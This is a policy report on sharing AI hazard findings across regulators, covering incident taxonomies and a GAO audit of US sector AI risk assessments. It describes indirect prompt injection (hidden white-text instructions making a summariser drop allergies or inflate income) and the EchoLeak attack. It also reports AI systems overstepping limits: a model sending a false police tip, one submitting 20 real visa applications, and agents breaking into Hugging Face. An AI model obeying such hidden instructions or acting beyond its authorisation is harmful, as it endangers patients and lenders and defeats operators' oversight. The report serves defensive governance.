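In a mixed design, the central team tests what is common to many uses, and departments test the rest. For a hospital chatbot, the central team could measure how often the underlying model invents facts and how easily users can get round its safeguards. The health department could then check whether the chatbot misses symptoms in elderly patients. The government could keep 15 of the 20 specialists from the earlier example in the central team and lend the other five to whichever department has the most urgent case.

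Every hazard also needs a department responsible for it. If a hazard has none, as with voice cloning, the central team could manage it until ministers assign it to a department, which they would have to do by a fixed date. The department would then have to publish either a plan for reducing the risk or its reasons for accepting it. Britain's register would have been more useful with such a rule, because a central team that only keeps a list can identify a neglected danger every year without anyone acting on it.

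The government should also decide in advance what happens when the central team and a department disagree. If a mistake could kill people, either should be able to stop the system while the other reviews the decision. If a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, the department could decide alone.

A third assessor can help with cases in between. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh the benefit of extra evaluations against their cost. With the same error rates as before, three independent assessors who decide by majority would stop about 90% of dangerous systems and 3% of safe ones, both better than one assessor would achieve. In the example of 1,000 systems, ignoring assessment costs, a majority of three does better than both two-assessor rules if missing a dangerous system is between about 3 and 124 times as bad as blocking a safe one.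 The third assessment costs extra and adds little if all three assessors rely on the same test, so the government should save it for systems where either mistake would be serious.

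## How does a shared vocabulary help agencies use each other's findings?

A shared vocabulary helps an agency find another agency's work and judge whether it applies. If a health regulator and a bank regulator use the same name for a hazard and record the same facts about the AI system, the bank regulator can find the health regulator's finding without knowing any medicine. A shared name doesn't show how serious the hazard is for banks, and it doesn't help if the law stops the health regulator from sharing its files. There is little direct evidence that common terms have improved sharing between agencies.

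### One finding, two regulators

Suppose hospitals use an AI assistant that summarises referral letters for doctors. The health regulator tests it with letters that contain an instruction to leave out the patient's allergies, written in white text on a white background. A doctor can't see the instruction, but the assistant can, and it follows it in 30 of 200 tests. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction reaches the model through a document instead of from its user.

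A bank regulator oversees lenders that use the same underlying model to summarise loan applications. An applicant could hide an instruction in a bank statement for the model to report a higher income, and the regulator wants to know whether anyone has tested the model for this.

Without common labels, its staff would have to guess which words the health regulator used. Say 12 of the health regulator's 500 records concern hidden instructions, and its staff called the problem "prompt injection" in five of them, "document manipulation" in four and "unsafe summary" in three. A search for "prompt injection" would find 5 of the 12, and the allergy test could easily be among the other seven. If every record had a label from a common list, and assessors chose the right one 90% of the time, the search would find about 11. (Assessors often do disagree about labels, so 90% may be optimistic.)

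The bank regulator could also search by model, which might turn up hazards its staff had never heard of. But hospitals know the assistant by its brand name, and a record that gave only that name wouldn't show that the lenders' software runs on the same model.

A useful record therefore needs at least six fields:

| Field | Health regulator's entry | How the bank regulator uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
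| Hazard type | Indirect prompt injection | Finds the record without medical terms |
| Cause | Deliberate attack; the model obeys text in a document | Asks who would gain by tricking a lender |
| System | Product, underlying model, version and settings | Checks which lenders use the same model |
| Harm | Possible injury, none so far | Replaces it with lost money |
| Evidence | Test letters, results and steps to repeat them | Repeats the tests with bank statements |
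| Date | When the tests took place | Checks whether the model has changed since |

A report of a real incident needs more than one date. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while Anthropic was testing it. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. The July date helps another agency work out which version of the model was responsible, and the later dates show how long detection and reporting took.

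The bank regulator can reuse only part of the record. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, argue that a model's weaknesses carry over to new uses, so nobody has to identify them again. But how much each weakness matters depends on the use. Hidden instructions are a serious problem for a lender that feeds applicants' documents into the model, but a small one for a lender that only summarises its own staff's minutes.

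The bank regulator should therefore take the hazard type, the system and the evidence from the health regulator, but judge the harm and its severity itself. It also can't assume the 15% failure rate applies to lenders, because a lender's software might remove hidden text before it reaches the model.

### The arithmetic of translation

Most agencies already have their own lists of hazards. They can keep these lists and build crosswalks, which are tables that match the categories of one list to those of another. If every pair of agencies builds its own crosswalk, *n* agencies need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, so nine agencies need 36. If each agency instead matches its list to one common list, nine agencies need only nine crosswalks.

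Three agencies need three crosswalks with or without a common list, but the list's advantage grows quickly as more agencies join. A tenth agency would have to build nine crosswalks under the pairwise system and one under the common list. If one of the nine existing agencies changes its categories, it has to revise eight crosswalks under the pairwise system and one under the common list. However, a change to the common list can affect all nine agencies at once.

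Going through a common list can also make translation less accurate, because each finding is translated twice. If each translation is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, about 81% of findings are translated correctly both times, compared with 90% for a direct crosswalk.

The common list also has to be detailed enough for agencies to find the records they need. Suppose the health regulator has 12 records under "hidden instructions" and 60 under "stolen passwords", but the common list has only "security attack" for both. A bank regulator searching for hidden instructions would get all 72 records, of which only 12 would be relevant.

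A good crosswalk records how closely two categories match. The health regulator's "document manipulation" may include forged letters that would fool a human doctor, which would make it broader than "indirect prompt injection". If the crosswalk listed the two as equivalent, the bank regulator would receive reports of forged letters that have nothing to do with AI.

Agencies can link safeguards in the same way. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) connect about 50 risk scenarios, and the requirements of various laws, to a common set of 42 safeguards. They work for Credo AI, which helps firms manage AI risks, and they designed the scheme for businesses. For example, documenting a system properly is one safeguard that helps a firm meet the EU's AI Act, a Colorado law and an international standard. Regulators could borrow the idea. If the health regulator recorded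 that removing hidden text had solved its problem, the bank regulator would find both the hazard and the remedy.

### How cybersecurity names its flaws

Cybersecurity specialists use separate systems to identify a flaw, name its type and score its severity. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in software that protected much of the web's traffic, has an entry in each:

| System | What it records | Entry for Heartbleed |
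| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | Which flaw it is | CVE-2014-0160 |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | The type of flaw | CWE-125, reading beyond the intended area of memory |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | Severity, from 0 to 10 | 7.5, or high |

Because the systems are separate, specialists can revise one without disturbing the others. Heartbleed scored 5.0, or medium, under an older version of CVSS. A newer version raised the score to 7.5, but the flaw kept its CVE number and its type, so people searching by either could still find the old records. A hospital and a bank can also use the CVE number to confirm that they mean the same flaw, even if they disagree about how urgently to fix it.

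The health regulator could already use part of this system. One CWE type, CWE-1427, covers software that doesn't properly filter what it passes to a language model. Some AI flaws also have CVE numbers, including EchoLeak, which researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak a company's data.

CVE works best when a flaw belongs to a particular version of a product and the maker can repair it. Hidden instructions work to some degree on many models, and developers can change a model they host online without telling customers. Bias in a benefits screener isn't a security flaw, so it would not get a CVE number.

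AVID's *Taxonomy Library* comes closer to what AI regulators need. AVID is a database of evidence about AI failures, and its main taxonomy covers ethics and performance as well as security. Its editors can label a record under several taxonomies, which they share in a machine-readable format. But the database is small. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) put it at about 40 vulnerabilities, while CVE has hundreds of thousands.

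A shared system also needs steady funding and staff. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds types and scores to CVE records. In 2024, NIST fell far behind on this work. An organisation that gets a CVE number without a type or score can identify the flaw, but it can't easily look up similar flaws or decide which to fix first. In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the database. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposes four structural changes in response, on the grounds that AI-driven threats are outpacing the usual ways of managing flaws.

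### Candidates for a common AI list

AI has nothing as established as CVE, but several projects could supply part of a common vocabulary. The table shows what three of them contain and how each would handle the hidden-instructions finding.

| Project | Contents | Place for the finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1,725 risks in 24 subdomains | "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" |
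| AIR 2024 | 314 types in four tiers | "Security Risks" is closest, but mostly covers people using AI to attack other systems |
| OECD reporting framework | 29 questions about an incident | No question about hazard type; harm would be "physical" |

The MIT repository is the broadest. Slattery and colleagues described a version in 2025 with 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies, and by March 2026 they had expanded it to 1,725 risks from 74. The compilers add a risk each time another source describes it, so the same danger can appear more than once. Agencies would do better to use the 24 subdomains as their common list. But the subdomain for security attacks also covers flaws in hardware and programmers' tools, so a bank regulator would still have to read through many irrelevant records.

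A more detailed list of attacks could solve this. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks on AI by features such as the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and includes a glossary. According to NIST (2026), an index lets readers refer precisely to a particular attack. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December 2026. An agency could use an MIT subdomain as the broad label and a NIST entry as the narrow one.

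*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) bases its categories on policies instead of research. It draws on a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the EU, the US and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. It sorts the uses they prohibit or restrict into 314 types, then groups these into 45 categories, those into 16, and those into 4.

Merging the policies took judgement. OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it, while Google banned the unlicensed practice of such professions. The compilers treated these as shared categories, which helps readers see which companies restrict medical advice but hides that OpenAI's rule depends on a review and Google's on a licence.

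AIR 2024 is also partly out of date. One of its US sources was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The compilers called the taxonomy a work in progress and planned to update it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out its framework for reporting AI incidents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The framework has 29 questions, chosen from 88 candidates drawn from four existing systems. Only seven are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

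The health regulator could therefore file a complete report without naming the model, giving a date or explaining how to repeat the test. The bank regulator might never connect such a report to its own lenders. The framework also has no question about hazard type, so "prompt injection" would appear only if somebody wrote it in the description. Perset and colleagues let countries make more questions mandatory. Regulators who want to reuse each other's findings should require the model's name and version, the date and the steps to reproduce the problem. They should also add a question about hazard type.

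### Do governments use them?

The OECD framework has come closest to official use. The European Commission sought to align with it, but not to adopt it, in its 2025 draft guidance on reporting serious incidents under the AI Act. Perset and colleagues were still encouraging national authorities to test the framework.

Even in the EU, the hospital and bank cases could end up in different systems. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft guidance has financial firms report major computer incidents on standard templates under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. They also file an AI Act report only if the incident involves fundamental rights, such as when a program refuses loans in a discriminatory way. The AI Act has a similar rule for medical devices. If hidden instructions caused an injury in a hospital and a bad loan at a bank, both might be missing from the AI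 Act's records.

The MIT repository's documented uses are mainly in research. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs it, describes its datasets as research resources and decision-support tools, and also offers a prototype that links risks to incidents, laws and safeguards. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that MIT researchers worked with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to label more than 1,000 governance documents using several taxonomies. These labels can help a regulator see which laws cover a hazard, but researchers assigned them, not the agencies that wrote the documents.

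US security agencies have started to write their own definitions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Hoefer gives an example from Anthropic's tests, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

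The hidden-instructions finding would not count as a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from an attacker's prompt injection as "instructed", because somebody told the model to take them. The distinction is sensible because operators need different defences against outside attackers than against models that exceed their instructions. But a bank regulator who searched only for control incidents would miss the allergy test, even though control incidents and prompt injections both involve a model doing something its operator didn't want. NIST's *AI Incident Management* likewise separates attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction, and sets out plans for different guidance on each.

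Countries could still agree on common terms before their own systems become too hard to change. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a proposal that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made in October at a meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and the details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports, including those of near misses. The hosts promised expert talks but did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

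### Same word, different meaning

Two agencies can use the same label and still misunderstand each other. Slattery and colleagues found that taxonomies used "privacy" inconsistently. One agency might count it as a privacy problem only when a model repeats a patient's address, while another might also include a model that correctly guesses a customer's illness from their spending. *Unite the study of AI in government* gives "fairness" as another word whose meaning depends on the field, and proposes a shared glossary.

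In the US, NIST and its partners now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most other governments would write "AI". Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting held in May, while the slides for *AI Incident Management* use the older term. A foreign regulator who searched for "AI incident" could miss the newer American documents, or find them and assume that they cover only systems more capable than humans.

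A shared list should therefore give each category a permanent code, as CWE does, so that agencies can still identify the category if its name changes. Each category should also have a definition and examples of what belongs in it and what doesn't.

### When the record can't travel

Labelling findings in a shared vocabulary doesn't give an agency permission to share them. Perset and colleagues designed the OECD framework to leave privacy, intellectual property and security laws in force. In the US, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. If the health regulator obtained the assistant's settings under a promise of secrecy, it may not be able to send them to the bank regulator.

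The health regulator could split its record in two, sharing the hazard type, the date and a contact while keeping the test letters and the company's documents in a restricted file. The bank regulator would then know whom to ask, and could run its own test in the meantime. The health regulator could also share the model's name if the law allowed it and doing so would not help attackers before the developer had fixed the problem.

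Companies can also be more reluctant to write better records. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time. That information is useful for preventing the next incident, but also for suing or prosecuting the company. A company might respond by filling in the labels and leaving the evidence vague.

Some incidents never produce an official report. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. A Californian agency that relied on mandatory reports would have had no report of the break-in to label.

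### Old records and shared blind spots

Updating a list to keep up with technology will leave some old records with outdated labels. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) counted 23 subdomains in December 2024, and there are now 24. The number of risks rose from about 770 in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

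An agency that needs five minutes to check each of its 6,000 records against a new list would take 500 hours to check them all. If only 1,500 of the records concern models still in use, it could check those first in 125 hours. It should also note which version of the list each label comes from, so that another agency doesn't mistake an old label for a deliberate decision not to apply a newer category.

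A common list can also make every agency overlook the same hazard. On average, the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 19. If nine agencies write their own lists, and each list independently has a one-in-three chance of including a particular hazard, the chance that all nine miss it is (2/3)⁹, or about 3%. If all nine adopt a single list with the same one-in-three chance, the chance that they all miss it is 67%.

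Real lists borrow from each other, so nine separate ones would do worse than 3%. A carefully compiled common list should also do much better than a typical one. But it inherits the gaps in its sources. *AIR 2024* left out company policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, because its compilers wanted rules they could compare directly with legal bans. Eisenberg and colleagues found that academic taxonomies often omit the risks of depending on outside suppliers, while industry ones say little about harm to society. A list drawn only from academic sources might therefore have no category for the hospitals' and lenders' shared dependence on one company's model.

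Agencies can reduce this danger by keeping their own lists alongside the common one and adding a "no match" option to their crosswalks, which would work like an "other" category.

### Have common terms improved sharing?

In 2008, before modern AI, the US Department of Homeland Security published a risk lexicon so that its many agencies would define words such as "threat" and "vulnerability" in the same way. It expanded the lexicon in 2010. The lexicon shows that a large department can agree on definitions, but not that staff used them or that agencies then made more use of each other's findings. In 2024 the department attempted to set common terms for AI risks to infrastructure by sorting them into three categories.

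*Unite the study of AI in government* argues that a shared language would help researchers in different fields work together, but offers no measurements. CVE, which assigns numbers to individual security flaws, is better evidence. Competing security companies use its numbers, so their customers can match one product's warnings to another's. However, CVE also came with a free public database and staff to maintain it, so its success can't be credited to the numbers alone. Identifying individual flaws is also easier than getting agencies to agree on what counts as discrimination.

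A government could test whether labels help by giving bank supervisors 100 findings from the health regulator, 20 of them relevant to banks. Half the supervisors would get the findings with labels and half without, and the government would compare how many of the 20 each group found and how long they took. Labelling 1,000 findings at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, so it would save time overall if it kept even one department from repeating a 200-hour test of a model that another had already examined.

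## What did seventeen US sector assessments of AI risk show?

In January 2024, nine US agencies submitted seventeen assessments of the risks that AI poses to infrastructure such as dams, banks and hospitals. All listed uses of AI, and nearly all suggested remedies. Only one estimated how likely the risks were, and none gave a level of risk. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), an audit for Congress, partly attributes this to a template that did not include likelihood.

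### Nine agencies and three categories

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the agencies that protect infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days, and every year after that. The agencies covered 16 sectors and wrote a separate assessment for elections, which are officially part of the government facilities sector.

CISA, the cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinated the work. It gave the agencies a template and a guide with three categories of risk:

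- attacks using AI, such as a convincing fake message that tricks an engineer into revealing a password;
- attacks on AI systems, such as feeding false data to software that helps run a power plant;
- failures in design or implementation, which make a system malfunction without any attacker.

These categories sort hazards by cause, and they can overlap. For example, an attacker might use AI to work out which false data would fool the power plant's software. The categories also cover only harm to infrastructure. A lending program that unfairly rejects applicants from one ethnic group doesn't clearly fit any of them, because the bank keeps working.

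DHS led or helped to lead eleven of the seventeen assessments, nine of them through CISA. But the agencies still drew on knowledge from their sectors. Of 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questions, 17 said their agency had asked for their views on AI risks.

### How GAO judged the assessments

GAO took six activities from federal guidance on assessing risk. It rated each activity as fully addressed if an assessment contained every required element, partly addressed if it contained some, and not addressed if it contained none.

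Identifying a risk involved four elements. For an AI system that controls a power grid, the threat might be a hostile hacker and the vulnerability an unprotected sensor. The likelihood would be the chance that the hacker could exploit the sensor, and the impact would be the damage from the resulting power cut. Evaluating the level of risk meant measuring likelihood and impact together.

The table shows how many of the seventeen assessments received each rating, and whether the 2023 template covered the activity.

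| Activity | In the template? | Fully | Partly | Not addressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document the method | Yes | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | Yes | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | Yes, but not likelihood | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | No | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify remedies | Yes | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Link remedies to risks | No | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The poor results are related, because an agency that left out likelihood could not evaluate the level of its risks or fully identify them. Most assessments included threats, vulnerabilities and impact, so adding likelihood would have completed their identification of risks.

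GAO also argues, less convincingly, that agencies failed to link remedies to risks partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. An official can write that checking sensor data protects against false readings without knowing how likely false readings are. One agency described the risks of using AI to run networks and mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable, but didn't say what the strategies were. Knowing the level of risk would not have fixed that omission. Risk levels matter more when an agency has to decide which remedies to pay for first.

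The ratings are also coarse. An agency that listed only threats would get the same "partly" as one that listed threats, vulnerabilities and impact. And GAO assessed whether each element was present, so a "fully" for remedies doesn't mean the remedies would work.

GAO did not name the sectors in its specific findings because the assessments may contain sensitive information. But it published totals for each sector, so the nine assessments led by CISA can be compared with the other eight. All nine CISA-led assessments fully addressed three activities, as did five of the others. Four of the nine partly linked remedies to risks, as did three of the other eight. CISA's assessments were slightly more consistent, but they had the same main gaps as the rest.

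### What CISA could still do with the reports

CISA found enough in common among the assessments to produce general advice. DHS published the results in April 2024, in safety and security guidelines for companies that own or run infrastructure. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, called the guidelines the agency's "first-of-its-kind cross-sector analysis" of AI risks to infrastructure (DHS, 2024).

The agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten types:

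| Type of use | Number of uses |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding operations | 22 |
| Improving performance | 22 |
| Automating routine operations | 21 |
| Detecting events | 19 |
| Forecasting | 16 |
| Research and development | 14 |
| Planning systems | 14 |
| Customer service | 10 |
| Modelling and simulation | 7 |
| Physical security | 5 |

Agencies could list potential uses of AI as well as actual ones, so these numbers don't measure how widely companies had adopted it. Improving performance is tied for first in the table, but the agencies reported relatively low adoption of AI for that purpose, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Companies mostly used AI for work that was already partly automated, and the most common uses involved making predictions.

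The agencies also agreed on many of the dangers, and consistently expected attackers to use AI to improve existing methods of cyberattack. Their remedies included checking data and models, having people monitor automated processes, training staff and planning for incidents. A dam operator and a hospital can both use this advice, so CISA could write it once for all sectors.

CISA could not tell from the reports which dangers were most urgent. For example, using invented figures, an electricity company might face one hazard from each category.

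| Hazard | Cost if it happens | Chance each year | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack using AI: a fake message tricks an engineer | $2m | 20% | $0.4m |
| Attack on AI: false data misleads the grid controller | $50m | 1% | $0.5m |
| Design failure: the controller can't cope with extreme cold | $30m | 5% | $1.5m |

Most of the seventeen assessments would have had no figures in the last two columns. When likelihoods are included, the design failure ranks first, with an expected loss three times that of false data. False data looks like the greatest danger if only the costs are compared.

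The DHS guidelines left this task to the companies, advising them to develop ways to measure AI risks and then decide which to deal with first. A company is well placed to do this for its own systems, but it can't tell whether hospitals need federal help more urgently than dams do.

### Time, data and the template

Agencies told GAO that the 90-day deadline was a significant challenge. CISA issued its guide to the three categories in December 2023, which left agencies less than two months to use it. The short deadline could explain why estimates of likelihood would be rough, but it explains less well why assessments would omit them. Under the same deadline, sixteen of the assessments included remedies and one included likelihoods.

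Most agencies also said that they lacked data on how their sectors used AI and what had gone wrong. David Hinchman, who led the audit, says in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024) that agencies were only starting to keep such records. The lack of data is the best excuse for leaving out likelihood, but it is a better excuse for attacks than for design failures.

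Even a short record can set an upper bound on the rate of design failures. Suppose 50 water plants have each used an AI pump controller for two years, or 100 plant-years in total, without a serious failure. If the true failure rate were 3% a year, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rate is probably below 3%, then, if failures are independent and plants report them. This calculation works badly for attacks, which are two of CISA's three categories, because attackers change their methods and targets.

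An agency that can't estimate a likelihood can still give a wide range or write "not known". Either would help CISA decide where to collect evidence. If it writes nothing, CISA can't tell whether the agency considered the question.

The template is the explanation that best fits the results. Agencies nearly always completed the three activities that it fully covered, and never completed the other three. Most agencies told GAO that they had followed the template, and GAO calls the incomplete guidance a key contributing factor. CISA's own nine assessments had the same gaps, although its staff presumably understood the template better than anyone.

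These explanations may overlap. CISA may have left likelihood out of the template because it knew agencies had little time or data. To separate the causes, CISA would have had to change the template and see whether the assessments changed.

It partly did so in August 2024, with a new template for the assessments due in January 2025. Under this template, agencies were to match remedies to particular uses of AI and include some numbers, such as percentages or rankings, but it still did not fully cover likelihood or level of risk. The case against the original template would have been much stronger if agencies had then linked remedies to risks but still left out likelihoods. GAO's later updates on its recommendation don't report the results of a second round.

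### Did the categories cause the gap?

The audit doesn't show that using categories led agencies to neglect risk levels. GAO had no comparison group of agencies that worked without the three categories. CISA also introduced the categories in the same guidance that left out likelihood, so nobody can separate the effect of the categories from the effect of that omission.

GAO did not ask CISA to drop the categories. CISA kept all three in its August 2024 template and added numbers. Chemical regulators have combined types and grades for decades.

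The audit suggests that sorting hazards by type won't prompt officials to estimate how likely those hazards are. An official can correctly file the false sensor data under "attacks on AI systems" without knowing whether it will happen once a year or once a century. A government that wants both kinds of information has to request both on its form.

A better form would require separate answers for likelihood and impact, and allow "not known" for either. CISA could then combine the two into a risk level where the evidence was good enough. Keeping the original figures would also let other agencies check the level and avoid the loss of information that Cox found in risk matrices.

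### What happened next

GAO recommended in December 2024 that DHS quickly fix the guidance and share it with every agency involved. Sharing it mattered because CISA had planned a workshop for the sectors it led but had not said whether the other agencies would receive the improved guidance. DHS agreed and promised guidance that included scores for likelihood and consequences, but it expected to finish by 31 March 2025, two months after the next assessments were due.

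President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than two weeks before that deadline. This ended the order's requirement for yearly AI assessments. A 2021 law separately requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors, but it is not specific to AI.

In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of all policies on critical infrastructure. The order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, set a 180-day deadline, which passed in September 2025. One of the order's aims was to move to a "risk-informed approach". That approach needs estimates of likelihood, but the review has delayed the work that was supposed to produce them. DHS told GAO that nobody can develop assessments for individual sectors until the government finishes reviewing a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security.

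The recommendation was still open in July 2026. DHS now expects to complete it by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first promised.

The government has meanwhile started other work on infrastructure. In July 2026, DHS proposed a security framework to replace one the administration had eliminated the year before, as Geller (2026) reports in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*. The same month, the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services will share information about software flaws found by advanced AI. Officials fear attackers could use the same AI systems to exploit weaknesses in banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

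The group could help a hospital fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. But a list of flaws is not a sector assessment, and it would not show that a grid controller fails in extreme cold.

CISA may also have less capacity to help. In September 2026, it was rolling back services for infrastructure after budget cuts (Alger, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*). Its new strategic plan, published in October, mentions AI only briefly (Geller, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, 2026).

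The delay affects estimates of likelihood more than categories. "Attacks using AI" is still a usable category almost three years after the first assessments, but any January 2024 estimate of their likelihood would now be badly out of date, because companies have since released AI systems that can find software flaws at scale.
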